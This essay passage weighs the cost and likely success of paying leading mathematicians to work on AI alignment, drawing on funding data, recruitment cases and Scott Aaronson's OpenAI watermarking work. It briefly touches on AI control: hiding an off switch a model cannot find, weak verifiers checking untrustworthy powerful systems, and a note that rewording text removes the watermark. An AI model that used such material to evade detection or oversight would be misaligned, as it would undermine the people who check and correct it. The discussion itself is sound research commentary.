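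All of this assumes that the 40 researchers exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2022 that people trying to avert catastrophe were short of researchers' time and attention, not money. His comments appear in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a LessWrong post that reproduces a debate among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. If he was right, the money had few better uses, and a funder with a large idle balance could reasonably gamble some of it on Tao. Conditions have since changed. Granted AI counts more than $200 million of new funding announcements in the first quarter of 2026 and calls the field oversubscribed. As a vendor, it has reasons to exaggerate the competition for grants, but if its description is even roughly correct, a funder could now fill 40 posts.

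### What if the best are a hundred times better?

Kokotajlo also guessed that the usefulness of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it. If so, $10 million would look cheap. He wrote that the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who are 10 times as productive as those at the 90th, and so on down to the 70th percentile, where people are worse than useless. He added, "Or something like that." He gave no data and did not say which population he was ranking or how many people counted as the best.

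Taken literally, the guess implies that if $250,000 buys a year from somebody at the 95th percentile, a year from one of the best is worth 100 times as much, or $25 million. If $250,000 buys only somebody at the 90th percentile, a year from one of the best is worth $250 million. In either case, $10 million would be far less than the year is worth.

But the funder does not know whether a mathematician new to alignment would be among the best at it. Suppose the mathematician would either be one of the best or contribute nothing. If the alternative is 40 researchers at the 95th percentile, the chance of being one of the best has to exceed 40%, because a 40% chance of matching 100 such researchers is worth 40 of them. For 40 researchers at the 90th percentile, a 4% chance is enough. The required chance therefore differs by a factor of ten depending on how good the researchers are whom the funder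 could otherwise hire, which cannot be determined from Kokotajlo's guess.

Hiring the forty also gives the funder forty chances of finding a star. If one hire in every 100 turned out to be among the best, 40 hires would include an average of 0.4 such people. The mathematician would again need a 40% chance of being one to match them, before counting anything the other hires produced. A heavy tail supports a huge offer to one person only if the funder can tell beforehand who is in the tail, and whether a Fields Medal helps with that is a separate dispute. Kokotajlo himself raised heavy tails to explain why MIRI could not simply turn its money into research by raising salaries, which is nearly the opposite use of the idea.

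### Refusals are cheap, but a wasted year is not

A funder keeps the $10 million if a mathematician refuses it, so many people's first objection, that Terence Tao would say no, has little effect on the comparison of price and stakes.

Suppose that approaching one candidate costs $100,000, the upper figure that a commenter in the Astral Codex Ten debate gave for a professional search firm's fee per hire. At $250,000 a researcher-year, each approach costs 0.4 of a researcher-year. If the candidate is certain to accept, the candidate's year has to be worth 40.4 ordinary researcher-years. If the chance of acceptance is 10%, the funder makes an average of ten approaches per acceptance, and the year has to be worth 44. At 1% the figure is 80, about double the figure for certain acceptance, even though the chance of acceptance is a hundred times lower.

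If the candidate is sure to accept but may produce nothing useful, the funder pays the full $10 million either way. If the chance of useful work is 10%, that work has to be worth 400 researcher-years, and if the chance is 1%, it has to be worth 4,000.

So doubting that mathematicians would take the money is a weaker objection than doubting that they would help. The main qualification is that a refused offer can also lose goodwill, which worried Zerner and isn't counted in the $100,000. This difference is also a reason to offer shorter contracts. At Colbourn's rate, a three-month contract costs $1.25 million, or five researcher-years, and the funder could stop there if the work looked hopeless.

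### The costs besides salary

Some of the other costs are easy to estimate. The extra $5 million for UCLA in Colbourn's example would raise the bar from 40 researcher-years to 60. He gives no budget for the retreat, but hosting 20 candidates at an assumed $25,000 a family would cost $500,000.

The value of senior alignment researchers' time is harder to estimate. Some would teach at the retreat, and somebody would also have to read each fellow's work, check its facts and listen to the case for its importance, as Kokotajlo pointed out about such research in general. Colbourn thinks none of these researchers can see a way to a full solution, and replies that they therefore have no better use for their time than helping someone who might. But a researcher who cannot solve the whole problem may still be making useful progress on part of it, and the value of helping a fellow depends on that fellow's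 chances of solving it.

If ten senior researchers each gave one week to the retreat, their time would cost about $50,000 at ordinary rates. But if they are at the top of Kokotajlo's distribution, those ten weeks are worth 1,000 ordinary weeks, or about 19 researcher-years, and cost the field nearly $5 million. Anyone who uses the heavy tail to justify the mathematician's pay has to apply it to the teachers as well, which makes the retreat's full cost much higher than its cash cost.

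### How $10 million compares in 2026

A $10 million offer has become smaller relative to AI safety funding. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, less than the $10 million people later joked about paying Tao. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on the field, so $10 million would have been more than a fifth of that. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts funding from the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The total for all the donors it lists was roughly $550 million in 2025, so $10 million is a little under 2% of that year's giving and about 0.6% of the giving expected in 2026.

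These totals are best guesses, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another. They also cover much more than technical alignment research, including policy work, training and defence against biological attack. If a third of this year's money went to technical alignment, $10 million would be about 1.7% of that third. A single safety research organisation, FAR.AI, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Four Canadian projects in the British-led Alignment Project receive much less, up to $165,000 a year each, presumably in Canadian dollars, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

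The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on safety, and the companies disclose little about it. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gives no figure for safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. The company has said that in a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development went to safety.

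Pay at these companies has made $10 million look less outlandish. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Az OpenAI bedobta a piros ászt az alkalmazottak kompenzációjánál* (2026), a Hungarian report of Wall Street Journal figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million that year, mostly in stock, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, reportedly has a base salary of $1 million plus bonuses and shares worth up to $150 million over five years, according to leaked details in Jamaica Gleaner's *Career* (2026). That could come to about $31 million a year, three times what people have suggested for Tao.

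The most famous figure, a signing bonus of up to $100 million, is disputed. In July 2025, Meta was reported to be offering such bonuses to top researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called such sums rather cheap beside the value the companies create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presents all three accounts.

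One of Colbourn's readers thought that if big technology companies found such salaries cost-effective for their own problems, this would be a strong argument for the fellowship. The salaries give it some support, since they show that employers with money at risk believe in large differences between people. But the Huxiu article explains the pay by what a company would lose if a rival hired the person, and quotes recruiters who reason that one improvement in training can save computing worth tens of millions. A company can check that saving against its bills, while an AI-risk funder has no similar test. Much of the pay is also in shares whose value depends on the company's success. Wang's package is a poor guide to the price of a year's thinking, because he also runs a division and came with Meta's purchase of 49% of the start-up he co-founded.

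Because of the pay race, Colbourn's $5 million might now be a pay cut for a machine-learning researcher with an offer from Meta, but it would still be an enormous rise for a pure mathematician on a professor's salary, who is less likely to have such an offer.

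## Would leading mathematicians take the money?

Many forum users thought the proposal failed because leading mathematicians would not want even an enormous pay rise. Yudkowsky had more reason than most to think so, because he had asked for advice about it.

### The advice Yudkowsky received

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would pay Tao if he showed up. He also wrote that whenever he raised the idea of making an offer, all his advisers told him that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already verified extensively that paying "doesn't particularly work" for university professors.

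The advisers need not have believed that mathematicians are indifferent to money. Anyone able to win a Fields Medal could probably have earned far more in finance or software, so those still doing pure mathematics at 40 have in effect already turned down much higher pay. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), the Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile of Tsimerman, argues that money is not the main motivation of mathematicians and philosophers, or they would have chosen other careers.

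As a graduate student, Tsimerman interned for two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part time for another investment firm, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He found hard problems and clever colleagues there, but went back to mathematics because he liked longer research projects, which were "freer".

Persuading someone to accept would not be enough either. Research on hard problems also depends on what people think about when they are off duty, which no contract can require. Mike Winer, a physicist who now works on the mathematics of alignment, eats three meals a day at the office and wakes with unfinished equations in his head, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times article. A fellow who found the subject dull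 could work the agreed hours in good faith and still give the funder very little.

This is a serious objection, but Yudkowsky's evidence for it is weaker than it sounds, because his two statements are about different people. The advisers gave an opinion about mathematicians of Tao's rank, but Yudkowsky did not say that any adviser had made such a person an offer. The verification was about professors, and he did not say how many there were, how much money they had turned down or what they would have had to do for it.

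He may have had in mind something like the salaries of over $500,000 a year that academics were said to have rejected. If so, the professors turned down jobs. A professor who leaves for a non-profit gives up tenure and students, and may have to move a family to another city. Colbourn's fellow could stay at home and would return to the same post after a year.

It is also hard to say whether the professors' refusals overstate or understate how reluctant leading mathematicians would be. One forum user replied to Yudkowsky that people like Tao or John von Neumann, who helped design the first atomic bombs and early computers, are a different breed from even excellent professors, and perhaps saner than the average genius. The user noted that von Neumann occasionally did contract work for extraordinary sums. Another user replied to a similar argument that von Neumann worked across several sciences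 anyway. His clients were paying him to do more of what he already did, whereas a funder would be paying most pure mathematicians to do something new.

### What else a mathematician could do with $5 million

Colbourn thinks few mathematicians have ever had such an offer, and none of his critics named anyone who had refused one. As a young man, he cared about science, climate change and human rights, and mostly thought that wanting money was crass. He came to see money as a way to advance these causes only after reading early effective altruist writing, and he suspects that many mathematicians have never thought of it that way.

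The suggestion that mathematicians could fund students or institutes of their own has merit, because it gives people who already have enough to live on a reason to want the money. Five million dollars invested at 4% would yield $200,000 a year, perhaps enough to support three or four doctoral students indefinitely. A number theorist might well give up a year of their own research for that.

But such a person would be working on alignment for the sake of number theory, and would spend the year working conscientiously while looking forward to the end of it. The exchange may also be losing its appeal. Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be preparing for a career that may not exist. Mathematicians who share that fear have less reason to endow doctoral places.

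Colbourn quotes a more modest hope from the forum user casebash, who suspected that an offer would make Tao curious enough to read some of the current research, even if he turned the offer down, and that he might make some progress without really trying. This is plausible, but Zerner's suggestion of $50,000 for one serious conversation might arouse his curiosity just as well as $10 million.

A funder could also rely less on pay and more on the terms. One forum user predicted that many academics in theoretical fields would take a sabbatical with no conditions attached. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will soon test something similar, though with a set subject. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian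 math researcher launches AI safety institute*. If the institute spent all of its first $10 million on that semester, it would have about $330,000 for each of 30 people, a fifteenth of what Colbourn proposed. If it fills its places, the size of the fee was probably not the obstacle to recruiting good mathematicians, though people of Tao's rank might still decline.

Other terms could put mathematicians off. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, warned that the goals of AI companies and mathematics were "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, which takes time and depends on human interaction, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Under Colbourn's plan, fellows would not have to publish anything and could discuss their work in confidence with a small panel. That would keep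 dangerous findings private, but fellows who worked that way would miss the conversation the medallists say they value. MAISI, by contrast, will bypass peer review to publish as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

A reader of Colbourn's essay also raised a social obstacle. The reader wrote that AI safety was more of a "scene" centred on the Bay Area than a research community, and that many people who could do good technical work would not fit in with effective altruists. The reader recommended writing up results to ordinary academic standards and making the field blander and more professional, which would cost much less than $5 million per person.

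### Kumar, Huawei, Perelman and Tao

Supporters of the proposal often cite Abhinav Kumar, who co-authored the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. He left an associate professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Its founder, Jim Simons, was a distinguished geometer, and Colbourn says Simons effectively recruited a top mathematics department.

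The case shows that a very good mathematician will sometimes leave both a university and a subject for an employer that pays extremely well, though the pay may not have been the reason. Colbourn says he would like to know more about such cases and can only guess at the motives. Hedge funds also offer quick feedback that alignment lacks, since a trader can tell from an account balance within months whether an idea was any good.

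Colbourn's other example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which has recruited four Fields medallists, including Laurent Lafforgue from the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. Money may have helped Huawei to recruit them, but Colbourn notes that all four continued to work on subjects very close to their earlier research. Huawei may not have tried to change their subjects. This is a discouraging precedent for the fellowship, because a funder who hired a number theorist on Huawei's terms would get more number theory rather than alignment research.

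Grigori Perelman is the usual example of a mathematician who turned down money. The Russian mathematician proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and the $1 million Millennium Prize in 2010. He told the news agency Interfax that he disagreed with the organised mathematical community's decisions and considered them unjust, since the American mathematician Richard Hamilton had contributed no less than he had.

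Perelman refused a million dollars that he could have taken without doing any further work. His refusal shows that money cannot persuade everyone, but it is weak evidence about other mathematicians, most of whom accept their prizes. Their acceptances are also weak evidence about whether they would take the fellowship, because prizes reward work they had already chosen to do.

Tao's recent grant is more informative. In April 2026 six UCLA professors, including Tao and led by the computer scientist Amit Sahai, received $250,000 from the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious university research. They want to build an AI system that poses its own mathematical questions, speculates about the answers and checks them with formal proofs. Tao said that exploring mathematics in this creative and rigorously verified way had previously been impossible but now seemed within reach, according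 to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026).

The seed grant comes to about $42,000 for each professor and pays for six months of research. Tao evidently did not need a huge personal payment to take up new work that excited him. The institute chose eight teams from 125 proposals, and they are competing for $10 million to set up a laboratory lasting several years. Forum users imagined paying Tao alone the same sum for one year. A funder who wanted his help with alignment might do better to offer something like the institute's program, with colleagues and a research goal he finds exciting, than to raise his pay.

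### Why mathematicians have been moving into AI

Since 2024, several prominent researchers have made roughly the change of direction the fellowship was meant to bring about, and they have explained why.

When Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was turning to AI safety, he planned to do the work at OpenAI. According to BetaKit, he told the Toronto Star that no question today mattered more and that he could best tackle it from inside a machine-learning laboratory. He had taken years to reach that view. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview with New Scientist, says he waited to see whether the technology would become as useful and serious as some researchers claimed. He then started using it himself and watched it solve problems he might have worked on.

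By September, Tsimerman had helped found MAISI instead of taking the OpenAI post, according to Jackson. AI companies can pay mathematicians very large sums, and people seldom give salary as their reason for taking a job, so recruits' public explanations are weak evidence of whether money influenced them. But Tsimerman's move to a non-profit that was still looking for donors fits the reason he gave.

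Ken Ono, a number theorist with an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, joined Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools to verify proofs and was founded by his former student Carina Hong. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalls asking himself whether he would serve science better by "writing 20 more papers that only people in my field will read" or by taking part in the AI movement. *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (Linh, 2026) reports that he called the move a "wild math + AI adventure" and said it was not a goodbye to his university.

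Ono and Tsimerman both took leave from their universities and so kept a way back, which supports Colbourn's idea of a sabbatical.

Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 out of fear and joined the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with eight employees. According to Antena 3, when a visiting statistician said that AI now solved in hours the problems he had expected to spend years on, Winer replied that this hurts one's pride, but that he worried much more about a future in which he and everyone he knew died.

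Other mathematicians have refused AI money. Companies occasionally pay about $5,000 for a problem to test their models on, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford declined an invitation to contribute in April 2025. He thought there should be "a broader, independent and public effort", and he helped create one, for which he and his colleagues wrote test questions from their own unpublished research, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He was willing to do the work but objected to the arrangement. An AI-risk funder is not an AI company, but a mathematician might still ask how independent a $5 million fellow could be.

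None of these people was responding to an offer like Colbourn's, and those who refused to move are less likely to have made the news. Even so, the moves weaken the advisers' claim, though they don't contradict it. Eminent people do change subject, but they seem to do so after becoming interested or alarmed. Money is more likely to help at that stage, by replacing a salary or paying for colleagues.

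The pay needed to recruit someone also depends on what they would give up, and since 2022 some mathematicians have come to expect their old work to lose much of its value. Tsimerman expects AI to overtake mathematicians within two years, according to Quanta Magazine. He says he loves being the first to solve hard problems: "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." Someone who shares his motivation and forecast may need little compensation for leaving. A mathematician who works mainly for understanding has less reason to leave, because a machine's proof does not by itself give anyone understanding.

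Tsimerman's pursuit of the Fields Medal is also evidence that outside rewards can change what a mathematician works on. About two years before he won, he realised he was close to winning. He dropped the small projects he did for fun and concentrated on the work most likely to impress the judges, including months of dense calculation he had long avoided. He said he "sacrificed enjoyment to try and win it".

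The medal comes with only 15,000 Canadian dollars, so the attraction was prestige. This supports Colbourn's insistence on a prestigious host for the fellowship, perhaps more than it supports the fee. But prestige in mathematics comes from other mathematicians, so a donor cannot buy it. Tsimerman also stayed within mathematics, where he already knew how to judge which problems mattered.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

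The economist Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School has tried to put a price on such changes by studying the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists normally propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also sets aside money for narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children, roughly $2–3 million at a time in the programmes he examined.

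Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, first asked whether winners of this money did research they would not otherwise have done. The winners may have been better scientists from the start, so he compared people whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

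He then estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction, using data on who applied to each competition, how much money was available, and how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the subject. If scientists whose work is further from the subject apply only when there is more to gain, the pattern shows how much money makes up for a given distance. He found that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common size of change in his data. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants.

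In an earlier version of the study, moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This implies the usual funds were about $330,000 a year.

By this standard the proposed offers are not extravagant. If biomedical researchers need millions of dollars to shift their work by 30%, $5 million could be too little for a move from number theory to alignment. Linear extrapolation from the 30% estimate gives about $13 million for a complete change of subject, though nobody knows whether the cost rises linearly.

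But the NIH's money pays for research staff and equipment, which laboratory scientists need and pure mathematicians mostly do not, and recipients can't spend it on themselves. A dollar of personal pay might therefore do more to change what someone works on than a dollar of grant money. On the other hand, Myers studied ordinary applicants, while people of Tao's rank have an unusual amount of freedom to lose.

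The more relevant result for the fellowship is that the NIH changed what scientists worked on for only a few years before they drifted back. Myers suggests that a lasting change may take much larger sums. One forum user had predicted that many mathematicians paid to work on alignment for a year would continue afterwards, partly to win a prize. The NIH results are a reason to expect fewer of them to stay. A funder should probably value the fellowship as one year of work and treat anyone who stays in the field as a bonus.

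Two of Myers's other findings are more encouraging. He knew of no major agency grant meant simply to let scientists change their focus, which supports Colbourn's belief that few researchers have ever had such an offer. He also found, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### Paying the wrong people

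An offer large enough to attract mathematicians who don't care about alignment also attracts people who care only about the fee, and it overpays anyone who would have come for less. Suppose a funder invites 100 mathematicians, of whom five are already interested and would come for $300,000, and another 20 would come only for $5 million. Offering $300,000 gets the funder five fellows for $1.5 million, while offering $5 million gets it 25 for $125 million. The 20 additional fellows therefore cost about $6.2 million each, and four-fifths of the group are there for the money.

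The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever some people would come for less. People who come for the money can still be good researchers, as the success of hedge funds shows. But motivation matters more in alignment, where a fellow who has lost interest can produce respectable work for a year without anyone being sure that it is irrelevant to the problem.

Colbourn also worries that fellows who start with good intentions might acquire a taste for riches and persuade themselves that making AI more powerful is a good way to get more. The money might tempt them to play down the danger, or they might sincerely decide that the danger is small and that building AGI is a good idea. He thinks there are already precedents, such as OpenAI.

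Mathematicians can end up in capabilities research without bad motives, because some of the AI work closest to mathematics aims to make AI better at mathematics. Tao's team at UCLA and Ono's company both do this, openly and for scientific reasons. Their methods could also help safety, since a tool that checks proofs may one day check code written by AI. Colbourn accepts that the boundary between capabilities and alignment research is unclear, because an AI system must be somewhat aligned to work at all. He uses "capabilities research" to mean work that ignores the risk of catastrophe. A funder could not rely on a project's title to tell which kind of research it was.

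This danger has probably shrunk since he wrote. AI companies now recruit mathematicians themselves, so the fellowship would less often be someone's introduction to the field. The companies also depend less on any one person's ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI said that thousands of its AI agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, according to The Straits Times. If that is how companies will make progress, one more mathematician adds little. Yet a fellow who spent a year among AI researchers would be easier to recruit afterwards, and the companies could offer more than the funder.

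The rough research plan that Colbourn wants from each candidate would exclude people who make no effort. But someone with $5 million to gain has a strong incentive to learn what the panel wants to read, and an honest newcomer may write a poor plan because they don't yet know the field. Interest would be harder to fake at the two-week retreat, where candidates would have to talk to alignment researchers every day, though very clever people can seem fascinated for that long.

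One of his readers suggested requiring fellows to spend part of the salary on socially beneficial projects. That would deter some people who wanted the money for themselves, and would hardly affect those who wanted to endow scholarships. However, a fellow who already gives to charity could easily get around the rule by making the same gifts out of the salary and keeping the money they would otherwise have donated.

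Neither the plan nor the retreat would help if a fellow changed their mind later. A funder might want fellows to promise not to work for an AI company afterwards, but California, where Tao and many of the companies are, does not enforce most such agreements. Three-month contracts would limit the funder's losses, but they would not stop a fellow from taking what they had learned to a company.

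## What has happened when something close to it was tried?

Nobody has run Colbourn's fellowship, but Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, left his usual work for AI safety after strangers asked him what it would take. He told The Texas Orator (2024) that he had spent 20 years on the theory of quantum computation. He differs from Tao in two ways. His field, which studies how hard problems are for computers, is closer to AI than most pure mathematics. He also answers questions from readers of his blog, so people could reach him without an introduction.

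### The question under a blog post

In early 2022 Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, marvelled at a DeepMind program that could solve programming contest problems. A commenter, Max Ra, asked what would persuade him to look into alignment for a week, a month or a semester. Aaronson replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects merely because he felt he should, and that his whole career had been "letting myself get nerd-sniped by one puzzle after the next", meaning drawn in by problems too interesting to resist.

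Aaronson added that money was not his main concern, though he does seem to have discussed a price. A LessWrong reader who had followed the exchange reported that he was provisionally willing to take a year's leave for $500,000. In June 2022 this reader urged P. to consider Aaronson before Tao, because Aaronson had already shown interest, knew the arguments and worked in a more relevant field. The reader thought funders could easily afford the money and should make a formal offer. P. answered that P. could do little except tell Aaronson to work on the problem in his free time.

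Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, had already seen the comments and written to ask whether Aaronson was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was. In June he announced in *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022) that he would start at OpenAI the following week.

The terms were close to those Colbourn had in mind. Aaronson took a year's leave and planned to return to full-time teaching. He worked mostly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and kept 30% of his time for his students and the quantum research centre he ran. But his employer was an AI company with investors and customers, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement. His announcement gives no salary, so the $500,000 is only a reported asking price, and OpenAI may have paid a different amount.

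Colbourn was encouraged, writing that, on the face of it, all it had taken was a serious offer, prompted by a couple of commenters asking a direct question. He suggested asking other top people what it would take for them to work on alignment, perhaps in a survey, which might also get them to consider the problem seriously. He acknowledged that Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time.

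In his own account, Aaronson gave that last point more weight than Colbourn did. He had known since about 2005 of Yudkowsky's appeals to drop everything and work on AI risk, but had kept his distance from the subject. Even if the danger was real, he used to ask, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?" He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that researchers such as Paul Christiano, a former student of his, had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, which Aaronson compared to the World Wide Web in 1992. The second was that systems such as GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, were now good enough for researchers to test their ideas on.

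Aaronson ignored the problem for some 15 years while people told him it was urgent, then took it up within months of someone asking what would interest him. The offer may have been necessary, but he was already interested when it came. This is evidence against appeals to conscience like P.'s draft email. It also fits what Yudkowsky's advisers told him about people of Tao's rank, since Aaronson said in effect that he could not make himself work on something that bored him.

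Respectability also mattered to him. When some critics sneered that he had waited until AI safety was fashionable, he admitted waiting until he could point to dramatic advances. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded for decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He argued that the best time to join a fringe subject was when one could foresee how it would become mainstream, as he had done with quantum computing as a teenager, though he admitted that this might be self-serving. If other eminent researchers think the same way, the open letter by Fellows of the Royal Society may have done more to recruit mathematicians than a larger fee would.

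Students had been counting on his quantum computing course, and he told one of them that this had given him more pause about leaving than anything else. Money could not easily fix that problem. The $5 million for UCLA in Colbourn's example could pay for substitute teachers, but they would not be equivalent to Tao.

### From complexity theory to a watermark

Aaronson began without a project. He spent a week in meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area and came home with three possible projects.

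One was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where "making the wrong query might kill you". Learning theory usually counts how many examples a learner needs and treats mistakes as harmless. A reader called Vanessa replied that she had been thinking about the same problem but hadn't found an answer she liked. She noted that a computer can efficiently find near-optimal behaviour in safe environments, but that in dangerous ones even approximating optimal behaviour is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method works in every case.

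Another possibility was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and to ask how hard such explanations are to find. The last was to study how a weaker agent could check the behaviour of a stronger one. Complexity theorists have already proved results of this kind, such as IP = PSPACE, which implies that a checker with modest computing power can verify the claims of an enormously powerful but untrustworthy machine by asking it a series of random questions. The AI safety researchers he met were more enthusiastic about such theorems than he was. Asked whether the theorems could provide key insights, he answered "maybe, on some level!" and said more work was needed.

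By November 2022, Aaronson's main project had become a way to put a statistical watermark in text that a language model writes, so that someone with a secret key could later recognise the text. He described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022).

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. The watermark changes only where the randomness comes from:

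1. A secret function takes the last few words of the text and assigns each candidate for the next word a number *r* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
2. If a candidate has probability *p*, the program calculates *r* to the power 1/*p*.
3. It chooses the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "wet" 0.4, and the secret function assigns them 0.5 and 0.7. Then "cold" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "wet" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the program writes "wet". Averaged over all the values the secret function could give, "cold" still wins exactly 60% of the time and "wet" 40%, so readers without the key see the same mix of words as before, and the writing gets no worse.

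The chosen words nevertheless tend to have high values of *r*, which the detector can measure using the text and the key, without the model. It recalculates *r* for each word and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which grows quickly as *r* approaches 1. In text that a person wrote, each word adds 1 on average. In watermarked text, a word that the model chose from two equally likely options adds 1.5 on average, and a word chosen from four adds about 2.1.

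If each of 200 words is chosen from two equally likely options, the expected total is 300, compared with 200 for human writing. The human total typically varies by about 14, so it would almost never reach 300 by chance. But if only one word in four offered such a choice, the expected total would be 225, which human writing would reach fairly often. The method therefore works better on long essays than on short answers, and it cannot mark a passage in which every word is predictable, such as a famous quotation.

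The watermark survives light editing, because changing a word affects only the scores of that word and the few after it. Rewording the whole text with another program removes it. The watermark also depends on the company that runs the model choosing to use it, so a student who wants to cheat can switch to a model without one.

The watermark is clever and used Aaronson's expertise, since functions that look random without a key are a standard tool of theoretical computer science. It is harder to call it alignment, because it helps people detect cheating, spam and propaganda, which are misuses of a system that does what its user asks. It does not make the system pursue what people intend. Aaronson had said from the start that he was interested in both the misuse of current systems and the dangers of superhuman ones, which he saw as two ends of one continuum. People who wanted to pay Tao were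 thinking almost entirely of the dangers of superhuman systems.

Aaronson tried the second kind of problem. He also considered whether developers could hide an off switch in a model that the model could not find. In the lecture he described regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who would encourage his concrete projects and then ask him for the mathematical definition of goodness, or of an AI that loved humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, but said it was hard to make progress on questions that large. A Fields medallist on a $5 million contract would probably face the same choice between a modest problem that has an answer and a very large one that nobody knows how to state.

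### How the leave ended

OpenAI had a working prototype of the watermark by the time of the lecture, but turning it into a product took much longer. Aaronson's leave, planned for one year, lasted two. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he thought he should spend his remaining months "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". That August the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI was still arguing over whether to release it. A company survey had found that watermarking would put off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users.

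A shortage of mathematical talent was therefore no longer what held up the watermark. An outside fellowship would not solve the problem of adoption, since a fellow who found a way to make AI safer would still need a company to use it. Colbourn imagines a small group accepting a proof and applying it to the first AGI. The watermark was far easier to accept, because it cost little, did not reduce the quality of the text, and was invented by someone working for the company that would have to use it.

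Aaronson had joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led and which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split the team up among other groups. When he joined OpenAI, Aaronson had written that he could not prove the company wasn't hiring him just so it could say he was working on the problem. He had been impressed by how seriously its staff discussed the questions, and thought people would have to judge him by his work.

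In the LessWrong discussion *scott aaronson is joining openai to work on ai safety*, one commenter would have preferred Aaronson to take the year off at his own expense and share whatever he liked with everyone. Another suspected that the largest benefit of hiring him would be social proof: if a reputable scientist took the problem seriously, researchers, funders and politicians might too. This is plausible, and it would be a reason to hire famous people even if they discovered nothing. But the effect is hard to detect afterwards. Tsimerman and Winer, who moved into the field later, said they did so because of what AI could do and what they feared it would do.

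Aaronson wanted to learn new things, do some interesting research, write some papers about it and enjoy a break from teaching, and his leave went well by those modest goals. Colbourn's proposal hopes for highly promising directions towards a full solution, but in two years Aaronson produced one good tool for a related problem.

Later events are more favourable to the proposal, because Aaronson's leave has led to more than the two years of work that OpenAI paid for. After returning to Austin, he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that Open Philanthropy was giving him a large grant to build a group of students and postdoctoral researchers. The group would work on theoretical computer science motivated by alignment, including some of the questions he had considered at OpenAI. In Myers's study, biomedical researchers drifted back to their old subjects after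 four to five years, and it is too early to say whether Aaronson will do the same.

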